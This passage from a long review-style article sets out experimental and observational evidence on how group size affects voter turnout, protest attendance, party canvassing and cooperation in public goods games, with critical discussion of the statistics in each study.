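| Electorate | Supporters on each side | Smaller side: equilibrium | Smaller side: observed | Larger side: equilibrium | Larger side: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 and 5 | 46% | 48% | 45% | 45% |
| 27 | 13 and 14 | 30% | 39% | 30% | 36% |
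| 51 | 25 and 26 | 24% | 39% | 24% | 36% |
| 9 | 3 and 6 | 41% | 44% | 37% | 40% |
| 27 | 9 and 18 | 27% | 38% | 23% | 28% |
| 51 | 17 and 34 | 21% | 33% | 17% | 27% |

As the theory predicts, turnout was lower in larger electorates (the size effect), higher in evenly divided ones (the competition effect) and higher on the smaller side (the underdog effect). The underdog effect arises because the larger side is usually ahead, so one more vote for it is less likely to make or break a tie. Electorates of three are an exception, as the calculation above shows.

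Electorate size reduced turnout less than predicted. In evenly divided elections, turnout should have been about a fifth lower with 51 voters than with 27, but it was almost the same. In the largest electorates, people voted at roughly one and a half times the equilibrium rate.

The smaller side's supporters voted more often, but not often enough to make up for being outnumbered. At the observed rates, a side with a third of the supporters would win about one election in four with 9 voters, but only one in seven with 51. The larger side was therefore more likely to win in a larger electorate, even though a smaller share of its supporters voted.

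Levine and Palfrey also found that people in small electorates voted less than they would in Nash equilibrium. Quantal response equilibrium, in which people sometimes err, explains both deviations. Errors pull turnout towards 50%, which lowers it in the three-voter election and raises it in large electorates.

Merlo and Palfrey tested this explanation by estimating the highest voting cost from turnout alone, although they knew it was 0.55. A model of self-interested voters who make errors gave an estimate of 0.57. It predicted turnouts of 44%, 35% and 32% for the three larger electorates, where actual turnouts were 44%, 34% and 33%. Adding altruism towards one's own side, or satisfaction from voting, did not significantly improve the fit.

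They also tried a model of ethical voters, who follow the rule that would be best for their side if everyone on it did the same. Such voters would turn out so often that the model could match the observed turnout only if the highest cost of voting were 5.9, more than ten times the true figure. This is strong evidence against the model for students playing for small sums, who had little reason to feel a duty to an arbitrary side.

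Errors alone cannot explain high turnout in very large electorates. If a vote had no chance of changing the outcome, the estimates from Merlo and Palfrey's self-interested model imply a turnout of about 26%. Lower voting costs would raise this figure, but the logit formula caps it at 50%, and many national elections have higher turnout.

### Online electorates of up to 600

Marco Faravelli, Kenan Kalayci and Carlos Pimienta (2020), in *Costly Voting*, recruited 1,200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for elections with 30 or 300 voters, some close and others one-sided. Voting required real effort rather than money. People who valued their time more voted less often, as the theory predicts. Turnout was lower in the larger electorate only when the election was one-sided, and closeness raised turnout only in the larger electorate.

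In large one-sided elections, supporters of the more popular side voted more often than their opponents, a pattern called the bandwagon effect. The opposite pattern, the underdog effect, did not appear. Faravelli and colleagues suggest that the bandwagon effect occurs because people enjoy voting for the winner.

*Ethical versus Selfish Motivations and Turnout in Small and Large Electorates* (Morton and Tyran, 2012) tested electorates of up to 600 voters. Its participants were non-students from a wide range of backgrounds, whereas earlier turnout experiments used students. In one experiment, the electorate was evenly divided and had 6, 60 or 600 members. In the other, it was split two to one and had 6, 30 or 300 members. In the basic election, each voter received 15 Danish kroner if their own party won and 5 if it lost. Voting cost 0, 1 or 5 kroner in the evenly divided elections, and 1 or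 5 in the others.

Turnout did not fall as the electorate grew, but it did fall when voting cost more. People in the minority abstained more than those in the majority.

Self-interest falls far short of explaining the turnout Morton and Tyran observed in evenly divided elections. At that turnout, the chance that one vote would make or break a tie was 78% with 6 voters and 28% with 60. They give 0.09% for 600 voters, but this appears to be a slip for 9%, because the other two figures imply a turnout of about 85%. A vote was therefore worth about 3.90 kroner in the smallest electorate, 1.40 in the middle one and 0.45 in the largest. A self-interested person with a cost of 1 krone should have voted in the two smaller electorates but not in the largest, and one with a cost of 5 should never have voted. If turnout was 85%, more than half of the people with a cost of 5 must have voted.

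Experience may explain some of the difference from Levine and Palfrey's results. Their students saw the outcomes of many elections and could learn how often one vote mattered. The groups may also have different reasons for voting, since students tend to be less generous than other participants.

### Ethical votes

Voting can also be a cheap way to support an outcome that seems right. In some of Morton and Tyran's elections, each member of one group received 19 kroner if their own party won and 15 if the other party won. In one version, each member of the opposing group received 15 kroner if their party won and 5 if it lost. If someone in the first group votes for the other party and that vote changes the result, the voter loses 4 kroner and each opponent gains 10. A single vote is fairly likely to change the result among 6 people and unlikely to among 600.

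Timothy Feddersen and colleagues (2009) argued that ethical votes should become more common as electorates grow, giving large elections a "moral bias". They tested this in small groups by letting one randomly chosen voter decide the outcome, so that a person's chance of being decisive depended only on the number of voters. When this chance fell, the ethical option did better, mostly because people who would have voted selfishly abstained.

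The prediction failed in Morton and Tyran's much larger electorates. Between 9% and 15% of voters chose the ethical option against their own interest, and this share did not depend on the electorate's size. Morton and Tyran allowed for mistakes by comparing these votes with those in elections that had no ethical option.

When the minority's own party was the ethical option, 10% to 15% of minority voters chose the majority's party instead, and their votes offset part of the moral bias. The ethical party gained slightly on balance, but no more in large electorates than in small ones.

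### Uncertainty about who is more popular

The voters in Levine and Palfrey's model know exactly how many people support each side. In other models, each person's preference is a random draw, but everyone knows the odds. Myatt (2015), in *A Theory of Voter Turnout*, argues that this certainty makes the chance of a tie collapse in large electorates. The next table gives the chance of an exact tie if 1,000 or a million people vote.

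| What people know about a candidate's support | Tie among 1,000 votes | Tie among 1,000,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 50% | 1 in 40 | 1 in 1,250 |
| It is exactly 51% | 1 in 48 | less than 1 in 10⁸⁹ |
| It could equally well be anything from 40% to 60% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200,000 |

When support is known to be 51%, the candidate will almost certainly receive close to 510,000 of a million votes. In the last row, any total between 400,000 and 600,000 is about equally likely, so the chance of a tie is about 1 in 200,000. With ten times as many voters, a tie is a tenth as likely, instead of practically impossible.

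For voters with equal costs and equal benefits, Myatt derives an approximate formula:

turnout ≈ (benefit of victory ÷ cost of voting) ÷ (population × width of the 95% confidence interval for the leader's support).

Myatt's example is a city of 100,000 people, of whom 75,000 are eligible to vote. An opinion poll puts the leading candidate's support between 57% and 62%, and people are willing to vote for a 1 in 2,500 chance of changing the result, so victory is worth 2,500 times the cost of voting. The formula gives a turnout of 2,500 ÷ (100,000 × 0.05), or 50%, and the equilibrium turnout in the model is slightly higher.

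In Myatt's model, an election can be close even when the leader has at least 57% support, because the underdog's supporters vote so much more often that both candidates expect the same number of votes. With the leader's support at 59.5% and overall turnout at 50%, about 42% of the leader's supporters would vote and 62% of the underdog's. The underdog's supporters vote more often because they consider a tie more likely than the leader's supporters do. Each takes his own preference as a sign that the underdog may be more popular than the polls suggest.

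The high turnout in this example depends on the underdog effect. If both sides voted at the same rate, a tie would require the leader's true support to be 50%, more than seven standard errors below the poll's estimate. If beliefs follow a normal curve, the chance of a tie would be less than one in a trillion, and no ordinary benefit would make voting worthwhile. The evidence for such a strong underdog effect is poor. In Levine and Palfrey's largest two-to-one elections, turnout on the smaller side was only about a fifth higher, but it would have had to be twice as high to equalize the two sides' votes. Both large online experiments found the opposite of an underdog effect.

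Myatt's formula also implies that turnout halves when the population doubles, unless victory becomes more valuable. In a population of 5 million, about the size of Scotland's, turnout reaches 50% only if people are willing to vote for a 1 in 125,000 chance of changing the result. Nearly 85% of those eligible voted in Scotland's 2014 independence referendum. Myatt considers it plausible that people there would vote at such odds, given what was at stake.

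For ordinary elections, he assumes that voters are slightly altruistic. Suppose that voting costs $5 and a voter believes their side's victory would make every citizen better off by $250 a year for five years. If the voter values other people's gains at 0.01% of their own, victory for 5 million people is worth $625,000 to them, or 125,000 times the cost of voting. This benefit grows in proportion to the population, which cancels the decline in the chance that one vote is pivotal. Altruism has the same effect in public goods games where each member's benefit is fixed.

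In *Altruism and Voting*, Evren (2012) similarly concludes that turnout stays substantial however large the electorate when some voters are altruistic and people do not know what share of the electorate is altruistic.

The altruistic explanation may be too flexible, because the model can match almost any turnout if researchers are free to choose the degree of altruism. Goeree and colleagues estimate altruism at 0.10, a thousand times the weight in Myatt's example, and at that weight everyone in his example would vote. The explanation also requires voters to believe that their side's victory benefits everyone, including people who support the other side.

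### Turnout in real elections

Observational studies of elections often show lower turnout in larger populations. Benny Geys (2006) reviewed 83 studies of turnout in places such as cities, districts and countries, and found this pattern overall. João Cancela and Geys (2016) added about a hundred more studies and separated national elections from local and regional ones. They found that population size helped explain turnout mainly in local and regional elections.

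Large and small places differ in many ways besides the chance that one vote matters. People in a village are more likely to know the candidates, meet neighbours who ask whether they voted, and have lived there a long time. A big city may have more newspapers and better-funded campaigns. Its government may also have wider powers, which makes winning more valuable.

Turnout can be lower in smaller electorates when different kinds of elections are compared. The CGO's *Does mandatory voting lead to more informed voting?*, a policy summary written for a debate in Washington State, notes that turnout is relatively low in small local elections, although each vote is likely to matter more there than in larger, more prominent contests. This is compatible with the calculus of voting if little is at stake locally, because the benefit b can fall by more than the probability p rises. But if b can differ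 between elections by an unknown amount, neither higher nor lower turnout in small electorates tests the theory.

Municipal mergers remove some of these differences, because the same people vote before and after their electorate grows. Simon Lapointe, Tuukka Saarimaa and Janne Tukiainen (2018) compared Finnish municipalities that merged in 2009 with similar ones that did not. Turnout fell after mergers, mainly in municipalities that were small relative to their partners.

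That fits the pivotal-voter model, but the change in a vote's expected value is probably too small to explain it. Suppose that 2,500 people vote in a municipality, that a candidate's support is equally likely to be anything from 45% to 55%, and that victory is worth $100 to each supporter. One vote is then worth about 20 cents. If a merger raises the number of voters to 10,000, a vote is worth about 5 cents, and few people would change their behaviour over a difference of 15 cents.

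David Dreyer Lassen and Søren Serritzlew (2011) found that after a Danish reform merged many municipalities in 2007, residents became less confident that they could understand and take part in local politics. A merger can also move the town hall further away, break up local party branches and replace familiar candidates with unfamiliar ones. Any of these changes could reduce turnout even if nobody thought about the chance of a tie.

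Some researchers have fitted the pivotal-voter model to many elections of one kind, so that the issue stays the same while the electorate varies. Hansen, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1987), in *The Downsian Model of Electoral Participation*, used school budget referendums in Oregon. Stephen Coate, Michael Conlin and Andrea Moro (2008) used local referendums on alcohol sales in Texas. According to Merlo and Palfrey, the model in the Texas study matched turnout well but predicted closer results than the real ones. If turnout depended mainly on the chance of being pivotal, lopsided results should have been rarer. An ethical-voter model like the one that failed in the laboratory described the Texas votes better, perhaps because people care more about a real local issue than about a side an experimenter assigned them.

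Field experiments can change what voters believe about their chance of casting the deciding vote without changing the electorate or the stakes. During the 2010 elections for US state governors, Alan Gerber and colleagues showed people polls that indicated either a close race or a clear lead. People greatly overestimated the chance of a very close result and revised their estimates after seeing the polls. But those who expected a closer race were no more likely to vote, and a much larger experiment in 2014 also found little relationship between the polls people saw and turnout. In elections with so many voters, a vote may be worth too little to influence turnout even when people expect a much closer race, so these experiments provide weaker evidence about small electorates.

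## Protest and party activism

Experiments on protest and party work change how many people someone expects to take part, but not how many could. Before a march, for instance, researchers tell some students that more of their fellow students plan to go than they had thought. Gerber and colleagues used the same method when they showed voters polls. This method does not measure the effect of group size directly, but it does test how people outside the laboratory respond to what they expect others to do. In most models of collective action, group size matters largely because it changes those expectations.

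### When other people's participation discourages or encourages

Decisions to take part are strategic substitutes if people become less willing to join when they expect more others to join, and strategic complements if they become more willing. They are substitutes in the volunteer's dilemma, where a second volunteer adds nothing, and complements in the assurance game.

Suppose a demonstration is a threshold game in which newspapers will cover it only if at least 20 of 100 supporters attend. A supporter is pivotal, meaning that their attendance decides whether the demonstration gets coverage, only if exactly 19 of the other 99 go.

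| Chance that each of the others attends | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being pivotal | 0.2% | 5% | 10% | 4% | 0.5% |

Supporters who expect a turnout of 10% have more reason to go if they learn it will be 15%, but those who already expect 20% have less reason to go if they learn it will be 25%.

A larger crowd can also raise or lower each marcher's risk of arrest. When police break up a march, they are less likely to arrest any given marcher in a big crowd, but they may be more likely to break up a big march. If there is a 10% chance that they break up a small march and arrest 5% of the marchers, each marcher's risk is 0.5%. If there is a 60% chance that they break up a large one and arrest 1%, the risk is 0.6%.

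According to *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019), recent models of protest mostly assume strategic complements, meaning that people are more willing to join when they expect more others to join. In these models, a larger protest is safer, more likely to succeed or more satisfying to have joined.

### Three experiments in which people held back

Cantoni and colleagues tested this assumption before Hong Kong's annual pro-democracy march on 1 July 2016. A week before the march, they asked students at one university whether they planned to go, and what share of the other students in the study they thought did. About 17% said they would go or probably would. The day before the march, the researchers told this figure to a randomly chosen two thirds of the students. Two weeks after the march, 1,234 students reported whether they had gone. The counts below are calculated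 from the published percentages.

| Student's earlier guess | Attended, not told the figure | Attended, told the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

After hearing the figure, students who had guessed too low raised their forecast of attendance by about 4.5 percentage points, and fewer of them marched. Those who had guessed too high lowered their forecast by about 9.5 points, and more of them marched. Each extra percentage point of expected attendance made a student about 0.55 points less likely to go.

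However, only 37 students marched. The difference among those who had guessed too low is significant only at the 10% level. The other difference is statistically stronger, but it depends on a comparison group in which only one person marched, although about a quarter had planned to. If five people in that group had marched, the difference would have been 2.8 points instead of 6.4. Perhaps the others stayed home because they expected a big crowd, as they would if they saw other people's participation as a substitute for their own, or the number was low by chance.

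The way the researchers measured expectations is also a problem. They paid students for a guess within two points of the true attendance, which rewards naming the most likely figure rather than the average of all the possibilities. A student who sees a 60% chance of 5% attendance and a 40% chance of 50% should answer 5%, although the average is 23%. On learning that only 17% plan to go, this student might settle on 10%. The student's answer has risen but the average has fallen, so a decision to stay home would look like evidence of substitutes when it actually shows complements. Nathan Canen and Anujit Chakraborty published an article on this problem in 2023. It does not arise if students' beliefs are symmetrical around a single peak.

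An experiment in a less dangerous setting gave a similar result. Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021), in *Free-Riding for Future*, surveyed adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne before the September 2019 climate strike, the first to which organisers explicitly invited adults. About 35% planned to go or leaned towards going, and the researchers told two thirds of the participants their own city's figure. Of the 1,510 people who completed all three surveys, 11% attended. Each extra percentage point of attendance that a person expected made them about 0.7 percentage points less likely to go (95% confidence interval roughly 0.3 to 1.1). The information moved expectations by only four to six points, so it would have changed attendance by three or four points.

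The randomly assigned information showed that expecting more others to attend made people less likely to attend themselves. A simple survey would have suggested the opposite, since people who expected more others to attend were slightly more likely to attend, perhaps because committed people tend to have committed friends.

Free riding also occurred in party work, even among people who had signed up for a party's campaign e-mails. In *Political Activists as Free-Riders* (Hager, Hensel and colleagues, 2022), a large Western European party surveyed 1,411 of its supporters eight weeks before a general election. Half of them learned that 37% of party members planned to canvass door to door for votes. Most had expected far fewer, and the median guess was 10%. The supporters did not know they were in an experiment, and canvassers used a smartphone app to record the doors they visited.

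Those who heard the figure planned to canvass for about one day less than the others, who planned an average of 4.4 days. They also knocked on 13 fewer doors than the others' average of 35, a fall of 38%. The fall in planned days is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall in doors is significant only at the 10% level. The share who canvassed at all hardly changed.

If free riding explains these results, supporters who had guessed above 37% should have done more after hearing that fewer people planned to canvass than they had thought. Hager and colleagues estimated that these supporters did less, but too few people had guessed that high for the estimate to be reliable. The decision was also not strictly one-shot, because supporters had eight weeks to see what others were doing. Hearing the figure had its largest effect in the last two weeks, when supporters who had heard it knocked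 on about half as many doors as those who had not.

The party's organisers had assumed that supporters would be more likely to canvass if they expected others to do so. They sent supporters messages such as "Everybody goes from door to door! Participate as well!", which may have kept some of them at home.

### A protest and its counterprotest

*Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* (Hager, Hensel and colleagues, 2022), by the same research team, reports effects in both directions. The team studied two protests by the AfD, a far-right German party, in Berlin in May 2018 and Erfurt in May 2019, and the left-leaning counterprotests on the same days. They recruited 1,464 likely protesters from both sides through Facebook advertisements.

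Each respondent saw one expert forecast of turnout for their own side and one for the other. The researchers had collected low and high forecasts from sources such as police, journalists and academics, and chose at random which to show. The forecasts were 5,000 or 10,000 people in Berlin, and 1,000 or 3,000 in Erfurt. Respondents rated on a four-point scale how likely they were to attend.

A forecast of high turnout at their own side's protest lowered right-leaning respondents' willingness to attend by 0.15 standard deviations and raised left-leaning respondents' willingness by 0.17. The share planning to attend fell by 6.1 percentage points from about 41% on the right and rose by 5.8 points from about 25% on the left. Both effects are statistically significant.

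The forecast for the opposing protest had no significant effect on either side. The estimates were 0.04 and 0.08 standard deviations, so a modest effect remains possible. In a companion experiment during the canvassing campaign, however, Hager and colleagues found that news of stronger competition from another party's activists cut canvassing by 30%.

To measure attendance, the researchers asked people to send a photograph of themselves at the protest. Nobody did so in Erfurt and few did in Berlin. The effects in the Berlin photograph data were in the same directions as those in the stated plans, but were significant only on the left.

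| Study | Sample | Planned to take part | Took part | Effect of expecting more participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantoni and colleagues, Hong Kong march | 1,234 students | 17% | 3% | 0.55 points less likely to attend per extra point expected |
| Jarke-Neuert and colleagues, climate strike | 1,510 adults | 35% | 11% | 0.7 points less likely to attend per extra point expected |
| Hager and colleagues, canvassing | 1,411 party supporters | 49% | 12% | 38% fewer doors |
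| Hager and colleagues, AfD protests | Part of 1,464 | About 41% | Unknown | 6 points fewer plan to attend |
| Hager and colleagues, counterprotests | Part of 1,464 | About 25% | Unknown | 6 points more plan to attend |

### Why the effects differ

Hager and colleagues attribute the difference between left and right to social motives. Compared with right-leaning respondents, left-leaning ones knew more people who had protested, had been to more protests (6.1 on average, compared with 4.8) and were more likely to call protests fun. Berlin's nightclubs organised an anti-AfD procession with electronic music, and the Erfurt counterprotest included a free pop concert, while the AfD events offered only speeches. In a representative survey, 43% of Germans said they would praise the Berlin counterprotesters, compared with 20% who said they would praise the AfD's marchers.

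These facts fit the explanation, but the two movements differ in many other ways, and the researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. Public disapproval could equally have had the opposite effect, since people who fear scorn might prefer a large crowd.

Comparisons within a movement are more informative. Among AfD supporters, a high turnout forecast for their own protest reduced willingness to attend by 0.4 standard deviations in people who had never protested before and by 0.08 in those who had. Similarly, in the canvassing experiment, hearing that others planned to canvass discouraged supporters with weak ties to the party but had roughly no effect on those whose ties were one standard deviation stronger than average. Social ties therefore seem to weaken free riding, but they did not clearly make people more willing to join when they expected others to in either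 case. This means they explain the lack of a negative effect on the left better than they explain the positive effect.

The climate strike was also part of a broad movement that drew large crowds, but decisions to join it were substitutes, meaning that people were less likely to take part when they expected more others to. The study sampled ordinary adults from a market-research panel, whereas the Facebook advertisements reached people interested in political activism. This difference fits the idea that ties matter more than the kind of cause.

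A threshold could also explain why left and right responded differently to the same forecasts. Since 2002, right-wing protests in Germany have drawn about 3,000 people on average and left-wing protests about 28,000. An AfD supporter who saw a forecast of 10,000 could therefore have thought the protest was already a success, while a left-leaning supporter could have thought it still needed people. However, supporters cannot simply have been trying to outnumber the other side, or the forecast for the opposing protest should have mattered more.

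In Hong Kong, students thought that a larger march was more likely to achieve democratic reform but also more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. Fear of a crackdown may have contributed to the result there, but it can hardly explain why people held back from a legal climate rally or from canvassing. Another reason, Cantoni and colleagues suggest, is that going to a small march shows stronger convictions than going to a large one, which matters to people who want to impress committed friends. They think this probably applies to protests generally, though more strongly to some.

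"Protests as Strategic Games" predicts that expecting a larger turnout will encourage people to join (strategic complements) more often in one-shot uprisings that will either topple a dictator or end in defeat. If a crackdown is certain whatever the size of the crowd, a larger crowd makes each person safer without making a crackdown more likely. Hong Kong's marches, by contrast, belong to a long movement in which a good turnout is an achievement in itself. Nobody has run a turnout experiment during an uprising, so the evidence that expecting a larger turnout discourages people from joining (strategic substitutes) comes from settings where the theory predicts this effect is most likely.

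Activists' own explanations suggest that people within one movement react differently to others' participation. Hager and colleagues asked 150 activists what they would do if more party members planned to canvass than they had thought. About 35% said they would do less, 18% said they would do more and 47% said they would change nothing. Of those who would do less, 79% gave reasons that amount to free riding. Among those who would do more, common reasons were enjoyment, a stronger sense of belonging or a belief that canvassing would achieve more.

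A later paper by the same team, *Political Activists are Not Driven by Instrumental Motives* (Hager, Hensel and colleagues, 2024), complicates this account. Randomly chosen party activists learned that canvassing is effective. The researchers concluded that activists do not work mainly to win votes or advance their careers. But activists who hold back because others are already canvassing should care whether canvassing is worth doing.

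News of a large crowd can also change what people think of a movement. *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders* (Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments conducted during a German national election. People who learned about turnout at climate demonstrations saw the movement as more effective, but their environmental attitudes and voting intentions did not change. Seeing the movement as effective might lead people to join it or convince them that it doesn't need them.

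In June 2026, Baumert and colleagues began a replication of the Hong Kong experiment in a new setting, which they had registered the day before in *The Dynamics of Collective Action* (2026). They planned to tell participants both how many of their peers plan to protest and how those peers judge people who protest, which could help to separate social approval from the other explanations.

### Plans and attendance

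For each person who took part, three to six had said that they would or probably would. This gap matters most for the AfD protests and counterprotests, where nearly all the evidence is about what people planned to do.

Plans still predicted behaviour in the canvassing experiment, where the correlation between planning to canvass and doing so was 0.33. Together with the overall rates, this implies that about 23% of those who planned to canvass did so, compared with 1% or 2% of those who had not planned to. If likely protesters acted on their plans at the same rates, a change of 6 percentage points in the share who plan to attend would change attendance by little more than 1 point.

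In relative terms, though, the effect on behaviour may be no smaller than the effect on plans. Supporters who heard the canvassing figure planned 24% fewer days of canvassing than the others and canvassed on 22% fewer days, although the difference in actual canvassing could easily be due to chance.

### From expected turnout to group size

If decisions to protest are strategic substitutes, people are less likely to go when they expect a larger crowd. Suppose that the number of potential protesters doubles. If each were as likely to go as before, the expected crowd would also double, so each becomes less likely to go. But the expected crowd cannot shrink, as long as people respond only to its size. If it did, each person would be more likely to go than before, and with twice as many potential protesters, the expected crowd would grow. Strategic substitutes therefore imply a lower contribution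 rate in a larger group, but not lower total contributions.

The climate-strike estimate gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose that 11% of a city's people attend, that everyone predicts the crowd correctly, and that each person becomes 0.68 percentage points less likely to attend for each 1% of the city's original population added to the expected crowd. If the population doubles, the share who attend falls from 11% to about 8%, and the crowd grows by about 40%.

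The calculation assumes that people care about the number of protesters. In Hong Kong, the four German cities and the canvassing campaign, the researchers gave people a percentage instead. If people care about the percentage, doubling the population would not change their expectations or behaviour. Only the Berlin and Erfurt forecasts were numbers of people, and there the two sides reacted in opposite ways.

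A crowd could still shrink if everyone had a particular turnout target in mind. As in the earlier threshold games, people would then respond to their chance of deciding whether the target is met, as well as to the expected turnout.

Protest decisions are strategic complements when people are more willing to attend if they expect others to. A larger population could then have both a higher attendance rate and a much larger crowd, but only if people expect a good turnout. If they expect almost nobody to come, they stay home, however many potential protesters there are.

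## Is there a best group size for cooperation?

Contributions rise with group size in some games and fall in others. If both effects occurred in the same game, cooperation might peak at an intermediate group size. This could happen when each contribution increases the good only up to a limit. Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019), in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, give the example of a hospital that needs 50 litres of blood after a terror attack. Each litre up to 50 can save a life, but any more saves nobody. Donors in a small town have little reason to fear that their blood will be wasted, but in a large city many people can expect others to give enough.

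### A benefit with a cap

Capraro and Barcelo turned this idea into a one-shot game. Each player has 10 cents and either keeps it or cooperates by giving it up. Each cooperator adds 5 cents to everyone's payoff, including their own, but cooperators beyond the tenth add nothing. If j people cooperate in total, the payoffs in cents are as follows.

| Own choice | Ten or fewer cooperators | More than ten cooperators |
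|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5j | 50 |
| Keep the money | 10 + 5j | 60 |

A player who cooperates gives up 10 cents and gets 5 back if fewer than ten others cooperate, but gets nothing back if ten others already do. Self-interested people therefore never cooperate, whatever the size of the group.

If nobody cooperates, each player ends up with 10 cents. If everyone cooperates, each gets 15 cents in a group of three, 25 in a group of five, and 50 in a group of ten or more. The gain from full cooperation therefore grows until the group has ten members and then stays the same. In Barcelo and Capraro's earlier experiments, larger groups cooperated more than smaller ones when this gain grew with group size, as it did between groups of 4 and 40, and less when it was constant. Barcelo and Capraro therefore expected cooperation to rise up to ten members and then fall, as the cooperative equilibrium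 and the Charness–Rabin model also predict.

Most real benefits level off gradually, but Capraro and Barcelo used a sharp cap because they could explain it to participants in a few sentences. They leave open what would happen if the gain from full cooperation kept growing ever more slowly, like a logarithm.

### A peak at 15

Capraro and Barcelo recruited 1,195 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned them at random to one of twelve group sizes: 3, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80 or 100. About 100 people made a single choice at each size.

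Cooperation was highest in groups of 15. Between 3 and 15 members, the cooperation rate rose by about 1.9 percentage points for each added member (P = 0.0004), or 23 points in all. Between 15 and 100 members, it fell by about 0.18 points per added member (P = 0.004), or 15 points in all.

Participants did not have to answer comprehension questions about the game. Capraro and Barcelo point out that people who choose at random pull every rate towards 50%, which makes differences between group sizes look smaller. If a fifth of the participants had chosen at random, for instance, a true rise of 28 points would have looked like one of about 22. This assumes that confusion was equally common at every group size.

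The statistical evidence for the peak is weaker than the two P values suggest. Capraro and Barcelo first fitted a quadratic curve, which has to rise and fall equally fast on either side of its peak, and found nothing significant. This is little evidence against a peak, because a steep rise followed by a slow decline doesn't have that shape. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, argues that quadratic regressions are a poor test of whether a relationship changes direction. They can also find a peak where there is none, and according to *Two Lines*, a journal article on the same problem, they can do so every time when the true relationship keeps rising but flattens out. *Two Lines* recommends fitting one line to the low values and another to the high ones, which Capraro and Barcelo did next.

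But they split the data at 15 because that was where they observed the most cooperation. With 100 people at each size, an observed rate typically differs from the true rate by about 5 percentage points. If the true rate were 50% at every size, the highest of twelve observed rates would still be about 8 points too high on average. Splitting the data at a rate that is too high by chance makes both the rise before it and the decline after it look too steep. Lowering the rate at 15 by 8 points would make the rise about a third smaller and the decline about a fifth smaller. By a rough calculation, both would remain significant (P about 0.02), so chance at one group size is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

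The location of the peak is more doubtful. Pereda and colleagues suspect the result at 15 was an outlier, and without it they see a broad maximum around 25.

Groups of 15 also cooperated more than groups of ten, although the difference was not quite significant (P = 0.06). Capraro and Barcelo found this hard to explain, since the models predict a peak at ten. They suggest that some people cooperate only if they expect few others to, or that the difference is due to chance.

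Simple altruism could also explain it. Below the cap, cooperating costs a person 5 cents and brings 5 cents to each other member, which means nine people in a group of ten and 14 in a group of 15. Someone who values another person's gain at a tenth of their own would not cooperate in the group of ten, but would in the group of 15 if they were fairly sure that fewer than ten others would cooperate.

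### When fewer cooperators are better

In a group of 100, ten cooperators are enough to give everyone the full benefit, so a cooperation rate of 10% can be ideal. If all 100 cooperate, 90 of them each give up 10 cents without increasing anyone's benefit. A lower cooperation rate in larger groups therefore does not necessarily mean that cooperation is failing.

Ten cooperators out of 100 are ideal only if the group can choose who they are. If each member independently cooperates 10% of the time, the group has fewer than ten cooperators about 45% of the time, so members would do better to cooperate somewhat more often. The next table gives the shared cooperation rate that would maximise the average payoff for each group size.

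| Group size | Best common rate | Expected cooperators | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10 | 50 cents |
| 15 | 80% | 12 | 52 cents |
| 20 | 64% | 13 | 53 cents |
| 40 | 37% | 15 | 56 cents |
| 100 | 17% | 17 | 58 cents |

The best rate falls by 63 percentage points between groups of 15 and 100, while the participants' rate fell by only about 15 points. Many people in the largest groups gave up money that almost certainly helped nobody. Some may have enjoyed giving for its own sake, and others may not have worked out how quickly a large group would reach ten cooperators.

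### The same people in groups of 5 to 40

Pereda and colleagues put the same people into groups of different sizes to see whether their choices would change. Spanish volunteers played the capped game online in eight sessions, one every two weeks. The benefit stopped growing at ten cooperators for some participants and at 20 for the others. Nobody learned any results until the last session ended, which kept each decision close to a one-shot choice. Of the 200 people recruited, 107 made every decision.

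People cooperated more in larger groups (P = 0.014). The estimate implies that a cooperation rate of 20% in groups of five would rise to about 31% in groups of 40. No analysis showed a peak at an intermediate size. The height of the cap made no significant difference. About half of the participants never cooperated, and about a tenth always did.

However, the sessions ran in order from groups of 40 down to groups of five. If people had become less cooperative over the months, the results would look the same. Of the 12 people who changed their choice exactly once, eight switched from cooperating to keeping the money. They may have been reacting to the smaller groups or grown tired of giving. Running the sessions in the opposite order for half of the participants would have separated these explanations.

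A prize may also have discouraged cooperation. The quarter of participants with the highest scores at each cap entered a draw for €50, and a free rider always scores more than a cooperator in the same group.

The experiment also contradicts the earlier one less clearly than it seems to. The slopes in Capraro and Barcelo's data imply that cooperation would rise by about 19 points between groups of 5 and 15, then fall by only about 4 points between groups of 15 and 40. A study that stopped at 40 would therefore probably find an overall increase even if there were a real peak. The test of the cap was also weak, because the two caps give identical payoffs in groups of ten or fewer. With 56 people at one cap and 51 at the other, a difference of 15 percentage points could easily have gone undetected in any single session.

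Pereda and colleagues add that people like to be consistent. A peak at an intermediate size would require the same person to start cooperating and later stop, which may be less likely than a peak found by comparing different people.

### A game without a cap

If the cap creates the peak, there should be no peak in an ordinary public goods game. Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, tested groups of 4, 20 and 40 in such a game. Their 820 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, each decided once how many of 20 tokens to contribute. In some groups, each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member. In others, it returned 1.6 tokens in total, shared equally among the members. The two versions are the same in a group of four.

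| Group size | Given when each member's return is fixed | Given when the total return is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68% | 68% |
| 20 | 70% | 55% |
| 40 | 66% | 64% |

When the return to each member was fixed, group size had no significant effect on contributions. When the total return was fixed, groups of 20 gave the least, and significantly less than groups of four. Groups of 40 gave an amount in between that did not differ significantly from either, so the increase from 20 to 40 may be due to chance.

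The flat result in the first version also differs from Barcelo and Capraro's large increase between groups of 4 and 40. Their groups of four had given much less, so contributions had more room to rise. Wu and colleagues' game also had lower stakes. Keeping all 20 tokens gave a participant a 1% chance of winning $2, an expected value of 2 cents.

### Forest councils in India

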